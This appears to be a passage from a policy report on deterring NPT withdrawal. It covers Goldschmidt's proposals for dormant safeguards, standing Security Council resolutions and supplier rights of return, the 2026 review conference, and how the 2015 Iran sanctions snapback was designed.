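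Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department when North Korea left, has long argued for settling the consequences of withdrawal before the next case arises. In *Dealing Preventively with NPT Withdrawal*, Goldschmidt (2020) reasons that because nobody can deny a state's right to leave, other governments need measures in place to dissuade it from leaving. The events of 1993 and 2003 support part of this argument. China twice kept the Council from making firm demands, which it could not have done under a reversed vote. Sanctions could then have taken legal effect in April 2003, three and a half years before the first nuclear test.

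If such a rule had required a government to invoke it, the United States might well have held back, as it did in the Council that April. A rule triggered by the notice itself would have avoided this, but North Korea would then have disputed which notice counted. China would also have had to accept the rule beforehand. That is conceivable, because in January 1992 the leaders of the Council's members, including China, declared the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to international peace. Fourteen months later, when the case was North Korea, China would not act on that declaration.

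North Korea would probably have gone ahead anyway. It mined its own uranium and had built its main reactor itself, so a demand to return foreign equipment would have had little effect. It had also just given up its oil deliveries and two unfinished power reactors. China was its largest trading partner, and sanctions could not hurt much unless Chinese customs officers applied them. Even after voting for Resolution 1718, China told the Council that it had reservations about inspecting North Korean cargo. In *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*, Ford, a former American assistant secretary of state, also accuses China of shielding North Korea from UN investigations of sanctions evasion. He is a partisan source on Chinese motives, but the Council's own record also shows China's reluctance.

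The Security Council repeatedly tightened its sanctions until 2017, and North Korea kept testing. This is weaker evidence against sanctions than it looks, because a government that already has nuclear weapons has more to lose by giving them up than one still deciding whether to build them.

The Banco Delta Asia case suggests that North Korea cared about some penalties. In September 2005 the United States moved against the bank, which was in Macao and held about $25 million of North Korean money. North Korea refused to give up its weapons programme while the money was frozen. When it closed its Yongbyon plants under IAEA verification in 2007, it got the money back and received fuel oil. The American pressure worked without the cooperation of Chinese customs officers. But North Korea carried out its first nuclear test while the money was frozen, and it resumed its programme in 2009, so the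 freeze gave the other governments something to bargain with but did not change its aims.

A response agreed in advance would probably have brought sanctions about three years earlier without preventing the bomb. It might have slowed the programme, or made North Korea concede more in exchange for the oil and recognition it wanted. The case for such a rule is stronger for other governments. Ford notes that Iran, Turkey and Saudi Arabia have all since threatened to leave the NPT. These countries depend far more than North Korea did on foreign trade and on suppliers other than China.

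## Proposals to keep inspections in force and take back technology, 2004–2026

Governments and experts who wanted to make the next exit from the NPT less rewarding had to work around Article X, because the treaty is almost impossible to amend. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including the five recognised nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's board at the time. It then binds only the states that ratify it, so a government that wanted to keep an easy exit could decline to ratify. The proposals made from 2004 onwards therefore attach consequences to withdrawal through other documents, mainly inspection agreements, Security Council resolutions and supply contracts.

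### Inspections that outlast membership

The comprehensive safeguards agreements that lapse on exit follow a model from the early 1970s, published as IAEA information circular INFCIRC/153. Goldschmidt (2015), in *Securing Irreversible IAEA Safeguards to Close The Next NPT Loophole*, pointed out that the model does not cover what should happen to inspections after a withdrawal.

Older agreements based on INFCIRC/66, a set of rules that the IAEA drew up in the 1960s before the NPT existed, do not have this problem. They cover particular items, such as a reactor, the fuel that a supplier ships for it and the plutonium that forms in the fuel. Because the inspections are tied to these items, they apply whether or not the state belongs to the NPT. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the treaty, but all three have such agreements for some of their facilities. In *Saving the NPT and the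 Nonproliferation Regime*, Goldschmidt (2008) explained to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that the material stays under safeguards until the IAEA determines that they no longer need to apply.

Goldschmidt proposed backing up the comprehensive agreement with one of the older type. Before shipping a reactor or its fuel, the supplier would require the buyer to sign an item-specific agreement for the facility. That agreement would remain dormant while the buyer stayed in the NPT, and inspectors would work under the comprehensive agreement. If the buyer left, the comprehensive agreement would lapse and the dormant one would take effect without a vote or new consent from the departing state. He wanted the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries that agree on common rules, to make this a condition of all nuclear exports.

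The plan matters most for enrichment plants, which concentrate the type of uranium that can fuel a reactor or a bomb, and for reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel. Many of these plants are built domestically, so no supplier can impose a condition on them. Goldschmidt therefore asked the non-nuclear-armed members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group to set an example by volunteering their own plants.

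Goldschmidt also included the condition in a proposal for a fuel reserve owned by the IAEA. A country whose supplier had cut it off for purely political reasons could draw reactor fuel from the reserve, under export licences that the host states had granted in advance. To qualify, it would need a dormant agreement for the reactor and no enrichment or reprocessing plants of its own. It would lose access as soon as it gave notice of withdrawal from the NPT. This would be a small loss for most countries because, by his own account, no state with comprehensive safeguards had ever had to close a power reactor because suppliers refused it fuel.

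North Korea had almost exactly the arrangement that Goldschmidt later proposed, and it did not work. Its 1977 agreement for the Soviet-supplied research reactor, INFCIRC/252, was item-specific. It was suspended while the comprehensive agreement of 1992 was in force and was due to resume when that agreement lapsed. The IAEA's board maintained that the 1992 agreement was still binding, which would mean that the 1977 agreement was still suspended. North Korea held that the 1992 agreement had ended. Under that agreement's wording, this meant that the country again owed inspections at the research reactor. The agency could hardly demand those inspections without conceding that the broader agreement had lapsed, and North Korea had no reason to offer them. Inspectors did not return to the reactor under either agreement.

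The trigger was the weak point, because the two sides disagreed about whether the newer agreement had lapsed. A clause that takes effect when inspectors can no longer do their work, for whatever reason, would avoid that argument, since nobody disputed that North Korea had expelled them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group moved toward this approach in June 2005, when it agreed that suppliers and recipients should work out fallback measures for when the IAEA can no longer carry out its safeguards mandate.

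A better trigger would have achieved little in North Korea. The research reactor depended on Soviet fuel and could make only small amounts of plutonium. North Korea built the reactor that produced the plutonium for its weapons, so no supplier could have demanded an item-specific agreement for it. Such agreements would be limited elsewhere too, because inspectors check only the listed items and have no general right to look for secret sites, which are the greater worry once a state has left the treaty.

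A departing state can also expel the inspectors, whatever it has signed, but it would then be violating an agreement that is plainly still in force. It could not defend itself by claiming it had left lawfully, and the IAEA's board could report the violation to the Security Council without first settling the state's status under the NPT.

How long the inspections last also depends on the agreement's wording. In July 2008 the IAEA's board was considering a draft agreement for India's civilian reactors. The preamble linked India's acceptance of safeguards to "reliable, uninterrupted and continuous access to fuel supplies" from companies in several countries. Goldschmidt objected in testimony that India alone would judge whether it had such access, and could therefore end the inspections when it chose. The board approved the agreement a week later.

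### Standing resolutions for the Security Council

A dormant agreement binds only a state that has signed one, but the Security Council can bind every UN member. Goldschmidt proposed that the Council decide in advance, in two resolutions that name no country, how to respond to violations and exits. He cited as precedents Resolution 1373 of 2001, on terrorism, and Resolution 1540 of 2004, on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. Both imposed general duties on all states.

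The first resolution, which he drafted in full, deals with states that violate their safeguards agreements while still in the NPT. Once the IAEA reported a state for non-compliance, the Council would require it to give inspectors immediate access to any locations, people, documents and equipment covered by a special temporary protocol. The IAEA's director general would report within 60 days on whether the state was cooperating fully. If the director general could not confirm this, the Council would order the state to suspend all enrichment and reprocessing, including research. After another report, due within a further 60 days, the Council would order all other states to stop supplying the country with military equipment and end military cooperation with it.

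Goldschmidt's second proposed resolution covers withdrawal from the NPT. If a state withdrew after the IAEA had found it in non-compliance, its withdrawal would count as a threat to international peace and security. All materials and equipment that other countries had made available to it under comprehensive safeguards, or that resulted from their assistance, would have to be frozen immediately, then removed from the country as soon as possible under IAEA supervision.

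| Event | Consequence | New Council vote needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The IAEA reports a state for non-compliance | Wider access for inspectors | Yes |
| The director general cannot confirm full cooperation | Suspension of enrichment and reprocessing | Yes |
| The state still does not comply | End of military supplies and cooperation | Yes |
| The state leaves the NPT after a finding of non-compliance | The exit counts as a threat to peace; supplied items are frozen, then removed | No |
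| The state refuses to give the items up | Further sanctions or force | Yes |

The first resolution is much less automatic than it seems. Under the draft, the Council "shall forthwith adopt" each of the three follow-up measures, but nothing in the UN Charter allows it to bind its members' future votes. Each measure would still need nine votes and could be vetoed. Vetoing a measure it had promised to support would do a permanent member some political damage, though China's conduct towards North Korea in 1993 and 2003 suggests that this would not always prevent a veto. The Council could avoid the problem by writing the measures into the standing resolution, to take effect on the IAEA's report unless the Council voted to stop them.

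The timetable can also run longer than the NPT's notice period. Even if the Council voted promptly each time, up to 120 days could pass between the first measure and the third. A state that gave notice of withdrawal on the first day would be out of the treaty after about 90 days. The inspectors' wider access would legally survive its exit, because a Council resolution, not the NPT, would require it. But the later measures apply to a state "in non-compliance with its NPT Safeguards Agreement", and a state that had left would reply that it no longer had such an agreement.

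Both resolutions depend on the IAEA's board to find non-compliance. The board has 35 members, decides most questions by simple majority and has no vetoes, which makes it harder to block than the Council. But it still uses its discretion, and did not report South Korea or Egypt to the Council after their breaches of safeguards obligations came before it in 2004 and 2005. Goldschmidt considered this a dangerous precedent and wanted the board to declare both cases non-compliance after the fact. The board did report Libya in 2004, but for information only, and praised the country for its cooperation. If a finding led straight to a freeze on equipment, board members would probably be even more reluctant to make one against a friendly government. The European Commission was similarly reluctant when it had to propose fines for Spain and Portugal.

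The exit resolution would have applied to North Korea, which the board found in breach in 1993, ten years before it left the treaty. It would also apply to Iran, which the board has found in non-compliance and where legislators proposed withdrawal bills in 2026. It would not cover a state that had no such finding against it when it left.

Goldschmidt recognised that neither resolution could pass unless all five permanent members accepted it. He hoped that Russia would, because President Vladimir Putin had spoken in favour of a stronger non-proliferation system the year before and because the resolutions would not apply to past cases. He suggested that the European Union bring them to the Council. The Council has adopted neither. Each permanent member would give up in advance its power to protect a partner that left the NPT, and once the exit resolution was in force, any of the other four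 could veto its repeal.

### The right of return

A supplier can also reserve the right to take its goods back. The IAEA's founding statute of 1957 contains two versions of this idea. Under Article XII.A.7, the agency may withdraw material and equipment that it or a member state provided for an agency project if the recipient fails to correct a safeguards violation within a reasonable time. Article XII.C allows the board to call for the return of such items when it finds non-compliance. But both provisions respond to violations rather than treaty exit, and they don't cover most nuclear trade, which takes place directly between countries and outside agency projects.

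Since 1978 the US Atomic Energy Act has required any nuclear cooperation agreement with a state that has no nuclear weapons to let the United States demand back the material and equipment it supplied, along with any plutonium or other bomb-usable material the recipient made with them. The United States can do so if the state tests a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards agreement, as leaving the NPT would normally do. The Act also requires safeguards on American-supplied items to continue for as long as the recipient has them, whatever happens to the rest of the agreement.

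In May 2005 the United States proposed that other suppliers do the same. Sally Horn, a State Department official, told the NPT review conference that a state that leaves the treaty should not keep the benefits it gained as a party. *No Easy Out* (Cirincione, 2005) excerpted the speech and noted that it reflected proposals by other countries, especially a common position of the European Union. In 2004 France had argued that a withdrawing state should return, freeze or dismantle the nuclear goods it had bought abroad. Germany had suggested procedures for responding to withdrawal and non-compliance. The European Union held that everything a state had developed for peaceful purposes should stay in peaceful use, under safeguards, after it withdrew.

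Horn's statement went further than the others on timing. A notice of withdrawal would by itself be sufficient reason to suspend nuclear supplies, so the consequences would begin during the departing state's three months' notice. Suppliers could then ask the state to stop using what they had sold it and to destroy or return the items. Horn wanted suppliers to reserve these rights in their contracts, and suggested that the Nuclear Suppliers Group add a right of return to its export guidelines. If a withdrawal threatened international peace, the Security Council could also order the return under Chapter VII. Governments with the means could use their intelligence services and intercept secret shipments to the country, neither of which would require its cooperation.

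A month later the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed on its language for fallback measures and on a procedure for suspending exports to states that violate their safeguards agreements. It did not make a right to the return of exported items a condition of supply.

Using a right of return also costs money. Under the 2007 agreement between the United States and India, either side may demand its items back, but it must pay fair market value for them and cover the costs of removal. The two governments must first consult and take into account the effect on India's reactors. Goldschmidt proposed much stricter terms for exports to countries outside the NPT, including India. Each country would agree beforehand that if it tested a nuclear device, all nuclear cooperation would end and everything other countries had supplied, plus any bomb-usable material made with it, would leave the country under IAEA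 safeguards. Because the supplier would not decide whether to demand the items back, it could not give up that right in exchange for something else.

### What a supplier can physically recover

A supplier may be unable to recover its exports even with a perfect legal claim. Fresh reactor fuel is only mildly radioactive and can be shipped back. But once a reactor has run for years, neutron bombardment has made its steel core too radioactive to dismantle quickly, and a state leaving the treaty would be unlikely to let a foreign crew spend years on the work.

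| Item | Can it go back? | What else can be done |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh fuel | Yes, within weeks | Deliver it in small batches |
| Components not yet installed | Yes, if the state lets them out | Ship the critical ones last |
| Spent fuel | Only after years of cooling, in heavy casks | Take it back routinely while the state is a party |
| A reactor that has operated | In practice, no | Disable it or cut off its fuel |
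| Know-how | No | Do not share it |
| Locally built centrifuges | No supplier has a claim | Inspection, or dismantling by agreement |

The reactors promised to North Korea under the 1994 Agreed Framework show how little control a supplier has over equipment once it is in the recipient country. The American-led consortium stopped work on them at Kumho in late 2003, with the project about a third complete. North Korea would not let the consortium remove its construction machinery and vehicles until it paid compensation, and the last workers left without them in January 2006. But the consortium lost no reactor components, because it had not shipped any. The 1994 deal required North Korea to comply fully with its safeguards agreement before the key nuclear parts arrived, which it never did, and this condition protected those parts much better than a right to demand them back would have.

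A supplier that cuts off deliveries as a penalty can weaken its claim to what it has already delivered, as the dispute over India's Tarapur power station shows. The United States supplied the station's two reactors and agreed in 1963 to provide their fuel for thirty years. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Congress tightened the export rules, and American deliveries ended in the early 1980s, when France took over. India argued that the United States had broken its promise and so could no longer restrict what India did with the spent fuel, including reprocessing it for plutonium. The United States disagreed but never took the fuel back. Inspections at Tarapur continued after the agreement ended in 1993 because India accepted new item-specific safeguards there the following year.

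Canada had even less success with the Cirus research reactor, which it had supplied to India in the 1950s for peaceful use. India used the reactor to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. Canada then ended nuclear cooperation with India, but India kept the reactor running until 2010.

Routine return of spent fuel avoids most of these difficulties. Russia agreed to supply fuel for Iran's Bushehr power reactor only if Iran sent the spent fuel back. Goldschmidt noted that this greatly reduced the risk that Iran would extract plutonium from it. Under such an arrangement, much of the dangerous material has left the country before the state gives notice of withdrawal. When Goldschmidt testified, the public did not know what Russia could demand if Iran left the NPT, and he wanted suppliers to disclose such terms to the IAEA. He also suggested that suppliers lease fuel for the whole life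 of a reactor, which would make returning the fuel a normal part of the contract.

In the simple test of deterrence, a state stays if its gain from leaving, G, is smaller than the expected penalty. Sanctions raise the penalty, while a right of return reduces G. In the earlier invented example, the state left because G was 40 and the expected penalty from poorly executed sanctions was 27. If recovering or disabling foreign equipment cut G by a third, to just under 27, the state would stay even if the sanctions did not improve.

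Most countries with nuclear power stations depend on foreign suppliers much more than North Korea did. Turkey's first nuclear power station, at Akkuyu, belongs to a Russian state company. But a government that leaves the NPT to build weapons needs enrichment or reprocessing, not a power station, and the right of return covers those technologies least. Iran developed its centrifuges from designs and parts bought from the black-market network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, then learned to build them itself, so no lawful supplier could ask for them back. Goldschmidt's standing resolution would cover items "resulting from the assistance" a state had received, which might include some local copies, but it could not remove the engineers' knowledge of how to build more.

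Losing a power supply would still hurt a country, and a supplier can cause that loss by withholding the next load of fuel. For most countries, a fuel cut-off is probably a stronger deterrent than the right of return.

### Resolution 1887

The Security Council came closest to adopting these ideas on 24 September 2009, when it unanimously passed Resolution 1887 at a summit that President Barack Obama chaired. The resolution has three provisions on withdrawal.

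In the first, the Council undertakes to address any notice of withdrawal from the NPT without delay, including the state's reasons, and affirms that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. In the second, it encourages suppliers to make a right of return a condition of nuclear exports. Suppliers could then demand back the items they provided, and any bomb-usable material made with them, if the recipient withdrew from or ended its safeguards agreement or if the IAEA's board found it in non-compliance. In the third, the Council urges suppliers to require that safeguards on supplied items continue even if the recipient ends its safeguards agreement.

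The triggers are well chosen because they cover exit and violation separately, and a supplier could act on either. But the resolution only "encourages" and "urges" states to require such clauses, so a state that sells a reactor without one does not violate it. The Council's promise to act without delay commits it only to a discussion. It held one on North Korea in April 2003 and decided nothing. The resolution also omits Goldschmidt's central proposal, to declare in advance that an exit after non-compliance is a threat to peace.

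Still, the resolution gave suppliers a text to cite, and China and Russia had voted for it. An exporter that insists on a return clause risks losing the sale to a competitor that does not. Goldschmidt warned of this in 2008, when Russia, France, the United States and China were competing for nuclear agreements, particularly in the Middle East. A rule that all suppliers followed would remove that disadvantage, but the Council only recommended one.

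### The dispute over a sovereign right

At successive review conferences, members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries that includes Iran and Egypt, have resisted new conditions on withdrawal. They argue that Article X gives every party a sovereign right to leave, subject only to the conditions it states, and that adding others would change the treaty without a formal amendment. Many of these governments also see an imbalance, because the new conditions would fall almost entirely on countries that, like them, gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for access to nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear-armed states would disarm.

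Horn replied in 2005 that withdrawal remains a sovereign right, but that the other parties also have a sovereign right to consider what a withdrawal means for their security and to respond. The United States had a reason to take this position, since it had used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty three years earlier.

This reply is convincing for some of the proposals and weaker for others. A buyer that signs a contract with a return clause has agreed to give the equipment back, and Article X does not entitle it to keep that equipment on terms the supplier never offered. A state that signs a dormant inspection agreement has likewise accepted that it will take effect on exit. A supplier may also refuse further sales after an exit, since the treaty promises cooperation in peaceful nuclear energy to its parties. It is harder to justify requiring a departing state to keep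 inspectors at plants it built itself if it never agreed to do so. That duty would need a new legal basis, in practice a binding Security Council resolution.

The Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024) contains both kinds of proposal. The group, which has eleven members despite its name, including Australia, Canada and Sweden, affirms that withdrawal is a right and asks the parties to agree on principles for using it. It says suppliers should put return, dismantling or fallback clauses into their contracts and adopt standard wording for them. Such clauses rest on the buyer's consent. But the group also holds that everything a state acquired for peaceful nuclear purposes while in the treaty "must remain" under IAEA or fallback safeguards, and its explanatory note extends this to facilities that the state developed itself. A comprehensive safeguards agreement cannot be the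 source of that duty if it ends when the state leaves the treaty. The paper is gentler than the American statement in one respect, because the group asks governments to try to persuade the departing state to stay, including by addressing its legitimate security needs.

In 2024, a group of active exporters and treaty supporters was still asking for standard clauses, which suggests that the recommendation in Resolution 1887 had not produced them.

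### What the review conferences agreed

The parties to the NPT meet about every five years to review the treaty, and adopt their conclusions by consensus. A review conference cannot impose penalties, but it could change the legal position, because the Vienna Convention requires a treaty's interpretation to take into account any later agreement among the parties about its meaning. If all the parties endorsed a text saying that safeguards continue after withdrawal, a departing state would find it much harder to argue the opposite. Opponents therefore have good reason to block such a text, and the consensus rule allows any one country to do so.

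The 2005 conference, where Horn spoke, ended without agreed conclusions. In 2010 the parties adopted a 64-point action plan, but none of its points dealt with withdrawal. The 2010 conference's longer review of the treaty, in a part of the document that the president issued on his own responsibility, mentioned return and dismantling clauses as something suppliers could consider. The 2015 conference failed over the Middle East, and the 2022 conference failed over the war in Ukraine.

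The most recent conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) reports that the conference's president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated a 13-page first draft on 6 May, earlier than usual. Paragraphs 81 and 82 dealt with withdrawal. In the following week's discussion, transcribed in the United Nations' *Main Committee III* (2026), Japan welcomed them for affirming that states are responsible for violations committed before withdrawal. Cameroon supported them as a reminder that earlier obligations remain in effect, and Canada wanted to keep them. None of the three said the paragraphs provided for fallback safeguards or the return of equipment.

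Nobody at that meeting objected to the two paragraphs, perhaps because they mainly restated existing law. But some states resisted limits on access to technology, a related issue. Iran rejected any conditions on the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and China called for the removal of "excessive and unreasonable restrictions" on nuclear cooperation. Cameroon supported the withdrawal language but also proposed a paragraph saying that no arrangement outside the treaty may diminish the rights of states without nuclear weapons. Taken literally, Cameroon's paragraph could count against a common return clause by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which is an arrangement outside the treaty.

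The president then cut the text sharply in search of agreement. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026) counts 45 operative paragraphs in the third revision, down from 93 in the second. The last draft was eight pages long, with sections on disarmament, non-proliferation, the Middle East, peaceful uses and the review process, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026); withdrawal had no section of its own.

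The conference was divided at the end over Iran, not over withdrawal. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reported from diplomats' accounts that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", and that Iran refused. Iran also objected that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Viet did not put the draft up for adoption. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) noted that this was the first time three review conferences in a row had ended without an agreed outcome.

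Goldschmidt predicted in 2008 that many states without nuclear weapons would go on opposing stronger rules until the nuclear-armed states made more convincing progress on disarmament. Flatoff and Kimball found that in 2026 the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. If Goldschmidt's prediction is right, consensus on the consequences of withdrawal is further away than it was in 2008. The parties will not hold another review conference until 2031, but suppliers do not have to wait for it, since each can write a return clause and a dormant inspection agreement into its next contract.

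## How the Iran sanctions snapback was designed in 2015

The Security Council never adopted a general rule on leaving the NPT, but in July 2015 it approved an automatic response for one country, Iran. On 14 July, after almost two years of talks, Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) in Vienna with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran agreed to enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type, for ten years. For fifteen years it would enrich to no more than 3.67 percent, far below weapons grade, and keep at most 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. Iran then had about 10,000 kilograms, according to an American official in the White House's *Background Conference Call on Iran* (2015). In return, the UN, the European Union and the United States would lift their nuclear-related sanctions.

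Six days later all fifteen members of the UN Security Council voted for *Resolution 2231* (2015), which endorsed the deal. Under it, the earlier resolutions on Iran would end once the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken its first nuclear steps, which it did in January 2016. The snapback could restore six of them: 1696 and 1737 of 2006, 1747 of 2007, 1803 and 1835 of 2008, and 1929 of 2010. Together they required Iran to stop enriching uranium and restricted its missile programme and its trade in arms and nuclear goods. The snapback did not cover a seventh, 2224 of 2015, which had only extended the work of the experts who monitored the sanctions.

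### The veto problem

Western governments were giving up sanctions that had taken four years to build. If Iran later cheated, Russia or China could ordinarily veto any attempt to restore them. Samantha Power, the American ambassador to the UN, said during the talks that her government wanted a snapback that did not need Russian or Chinese support. Andrea Berger quoted her in *Explaining UN 'Snapback' in the Iran Deal*, an analysis written for RUSI, a London defence institute, in the days before the Security Council voted.

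Wendy Sherman, the lead American negotiator, described the snapback as "a sort of inverted vote" in Russia Matters' *Top 'Iran Deal' Negotiator Sees Limits to US-Russian Cooperation* (2017). It let the United States restore the UN sanctions on its own, which she called critical. Trade negotiators had used an inverted vote twenty years earlier, but the Security Council had not used one to restore sanctions.

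Iranian officials, by contrast, suspected that the United States would wait until Iran had carried out its side of the deal and then restore the sanctions on an invented charge. This account comes from The Nation's 2015 *Behind the Scenes*, which relies on two unnamed Iranian officials close to the talks. Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, asked his American counterpart, John Kerry, whether Washington wanted to end the sanctions or keep them. The ministers settled the matter around 6 July, when the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, accepted the American proposal. The Iranians decided that they could not reject the whole agreement over this point, and reasoned that Iran could undo its nuclear cuts if the sanctions returned.

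Lavrov and Zarif blamed each other for the mechanism in October 2025, after the sanctions had returned. Lavrov said that Zarif and Kerry had agreed on it directly, and called the wording "a legal trap", according to The New Region's *Former Iranian FM accuses Russia of sabotaging nuclear deal* (2025). Zarif replied that it had replaced a worse plan from Russia and France, which would have suspended the old resolutions for only six months at a time, according to *Zarif and Lavrov*, a commentary by the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC. Sherman is a better witness to Lavrov's part in the final design because she described it in January 2017, when nobody had yet used the mechanism and there was no blame to assign. She called him "quite central" to working it out.

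The plan that Zarif rejected would have required about twenty renewals in ten years. If each renewal had needed a vote, any permanent member could have ended the relief without accusing Iran of anything. Under Resolution 2231, the relief continued until a state complained. This was a gain for Iran, though smaller than Zarif later suggested. Iran International reports that he said the design kept any single country from using its veto to block or extend sanctions. Although no country could veto the return of sanctions, a single permanent member could use its veto to bring them back.

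Russia gave up its veto over restoring sanctions, and the Iranian officials suspected, without offering evidence, that Lavrov had received something from Kerry in exchange. Sherman's explanation is that Russia did not want Iran to have a nuclear weapon either and understood that failure could lead to war. Russia did insist that the deal set no precedent, because it feared that other governments would try to use the same tools against it. Paragraph 27 of the resolution therefore provides that the JCPOA's provisions set no precedent for any other state.

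### The dispute procedure

A state with a complaint was supposed to start with the procedure in paragraph 36 of the JCPOA. It would first go to the Joint Commission, on which Iran, the six powers and the European Union each had a seat. Any participant could then refer the matter to the foreign ministers. Either the complaining or the accused state could ask for the opinion of a three-member Advisory Board, alongside the ministers' review or instead of it. Each side would appoint one member, and the third would be independent.

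| Stage | Time limit | Extension |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission | 15 days | By consensus |
| Foreign ministers, Advisory Board or both | 15 days | By consensus for the ministers; none for the board |
| Joint Commission considers the board's opinion | 5 days | None |
| Security Council | 30 days | None |

Without extensions, sanctions would return 65 days after the first complaint. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Dispute Resolution Mechanism That Could Lead to the Snap Back* (2020) points out that the JCPOA did not limit the number or length of extensions. But the complaining state had to agree to each one, so Iran could not use them to stall.

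The complaining state also decided whether its complaint had been resolved. The board's opinion was not binding, and the Joint Commission could not dismiss a complaint by majority vote. If the state was still dissatisfied and considered the issue "significant non-performance", it could stop carrying out some or all of its commitments, notify the Security Council, or do both. Neither the JCPOA nor the resolution defined significant non-performance or required a finding by the IAEA.

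The two documents differ on whether a state had to go through these stages. Under paragraph 37 of the JCPOA, the notification was to describe the state's good-faith efforts to exhaust the procedure. Resolution 2231 only "encourages" participants to use the procedure, and the paragraph that triggers the Council's deadline does not list it as a condition. A state accused of skipping a stage could therefore cite the resolution against opponents who relied on the JCPOA.

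### Thirty days at the Security Council

Suppose France notified the Council on 1 March that it believed Iran was in significant non-performance. Under paragraph 11 of the resolution, any Council member could then submit a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If nobody had done so by 11 March, the Council's president had to submit one. The Council had to vote by 31 March. The Council also said it intended to consider the views of the states involved and any opinion from the Advisory Board, but this did not bind any member's vote.

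Under paragraph 12, if the Council did not adopt the draft, all the provisions of the six old resolutions would apply again as before from midnight Greenwich Mean Time at the end of 31 March. Under paragraph 13, France could prevent this by telling the Council before the deadline that the issue was resolved. Iran therefore had a month to negotiate, mainly with the state that had complained.

The Council would vote on whether to continue the sanctions relief, not on whether to impose sanctions, so if the draft resolution failed for any reason, sanctions would return instead of being blocked.

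| What happens to the draft | Ordinary draft to impose sanctions | Snapback draft to continue relief |
|---|---|---|
| The Council adopts it | Sanctions begin | Relief continues |
| A permanent member vetoes it | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| Fewer than nine members support it | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| The Council does not vote | No sanctions | Sanctions return |

If fourteen members voted to continue the relief and the United States voted against, the sanctions would return. Russia and China could not prevent this with their vetoes, because the only draft up for a vote would be one they wanted to pass. Keeping it off the agenda would not help them either, because under paragraph 12 the sanctions would return unless the Council adopted it. They could argue that the notification was invalid and that the countdown had never started.

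Paragraph 12 ended with the words "unless the Security Council decides otherwise", which allowed the Council to choose a milder response. But a permanent member that wanted the full sanctions could veto that decision.

Germany was in a weaker position than the other Western participants. It could notify the Council, but it had no veto because it was not a permanent member. If Germany alone was dissatisfied, the sanctions would return only if a permanent member vetoed the draft resolution to continue sanctions relief, the draft received fewer than nine votes, or the Council failed to vote.

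Berger thought in 2015 that a dispute that reached the Security Council would very probably end in snapback, because the permanent members would disagree unless the evidence of Iranian cheating was undeniable.

### Contracts and exemptions

Because sanctions could return in a month, foreign companies had reason to hesitate before signing long contracts in Iran. Paragraph 14 addressed this by providing that restored sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts signed before the snapback, provided that the contracts were consistent with the JCPOA, Resolution 2231 and the previous resolutions. Read literally, this helped very few companies, because contracts that the previous resolutions prohibited did not qualify and those they allowed hardly needed protection.

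Paragraph 15 was more useful for past business. The Council decided not to penalise companies retroactively for dealings that had complied with the rules, and encouraged governments to consult each other on reducing unintended harm. The Council also stressed that states should make sure Iran could not claim compensation for contracts that the sanctions had prevented. These provisions concerned only UN measures, so a company that complied with the resolution could still lose its business to American sanctions.

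Some nuclear work could continue after a snapback. The resolution exempted help with rebuilding the Arak reactor to produce less plutonium, converting part of the underground Fordow plant to make isotopes, and exporting Iran's surplus enriched uranium. These projects made it harder for Iran to build a bomb, so stopping them as a penalty would have made little sense.

### The expiry date

The snapback was available for ten years. Under paragraph 8 of the resolution, all of the resolution's provisions would end ten years after the JCPOA's "Adoption Day", and the Council would then close its file on Iran's nuclear programme. Adoption Day was 18 October 2015, ninety days after the Council's vote (Wisconsin Project, *Iran Nuclear Deal Takes Effect*, 2015), so the expiry date was 18 October 2025. A notification had to reach the Council about a month earlier for the thirty days to end before the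 resolution expired. A state that first went through all 35 days of the dispute procedure had to begin by the middle of August.

Iran wanted the file closed so that other countries would treat it as a normal member of the NPT, Kelsey Davenport told Just Security. Two days after the vote, the Iranian negotiator Abbas Araghchi rejected American suggestions of a further resolution and said the expiry date was well defined (Sepahvand, 2015, *Iran says US urge to alter nuclear deal irrelevant*).

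The snapback was set to expire more than five years before some of Iran's commitments, since the limits on enrichment level and stockpile ran for fifteen years from January 2016. The French ambassador, François Delattre, told the Council that it must be ready to reinstate sanctions "over the next 15 years", according to the record of the UN Security Council's *7488th meeting* (2015). For the last third of that period, the Council would have needed an ordinary vote to do so.

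A completed snapback cancelled the expiry date. The old sanctions had no end date, so once restored they would again be subject to the reverse veto that Caron had criticised. A participant could use the snapback in the tenth year, when its right to do so was about to lapse, to restore sanctions indefinitely.

### A response to breach, with one setting

The trigger for the snapback was a breach of the JCPOA, not an exit from it or from the NPT. The JCPOA had no exit clause or notice period, and Sherman described it as a political agreement that any participant could leave. Berger saw a possible gap, because only the state that had made the original complaint could take it to the Security Council. If Iran complained about sanctions, was not satisfied with the response and left the deal, the others might have no deal left under which to invoke the snapback. She recommended that a Western state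 file a parallel complaint, and that the resolution expressly preserve the right to notify the Council.

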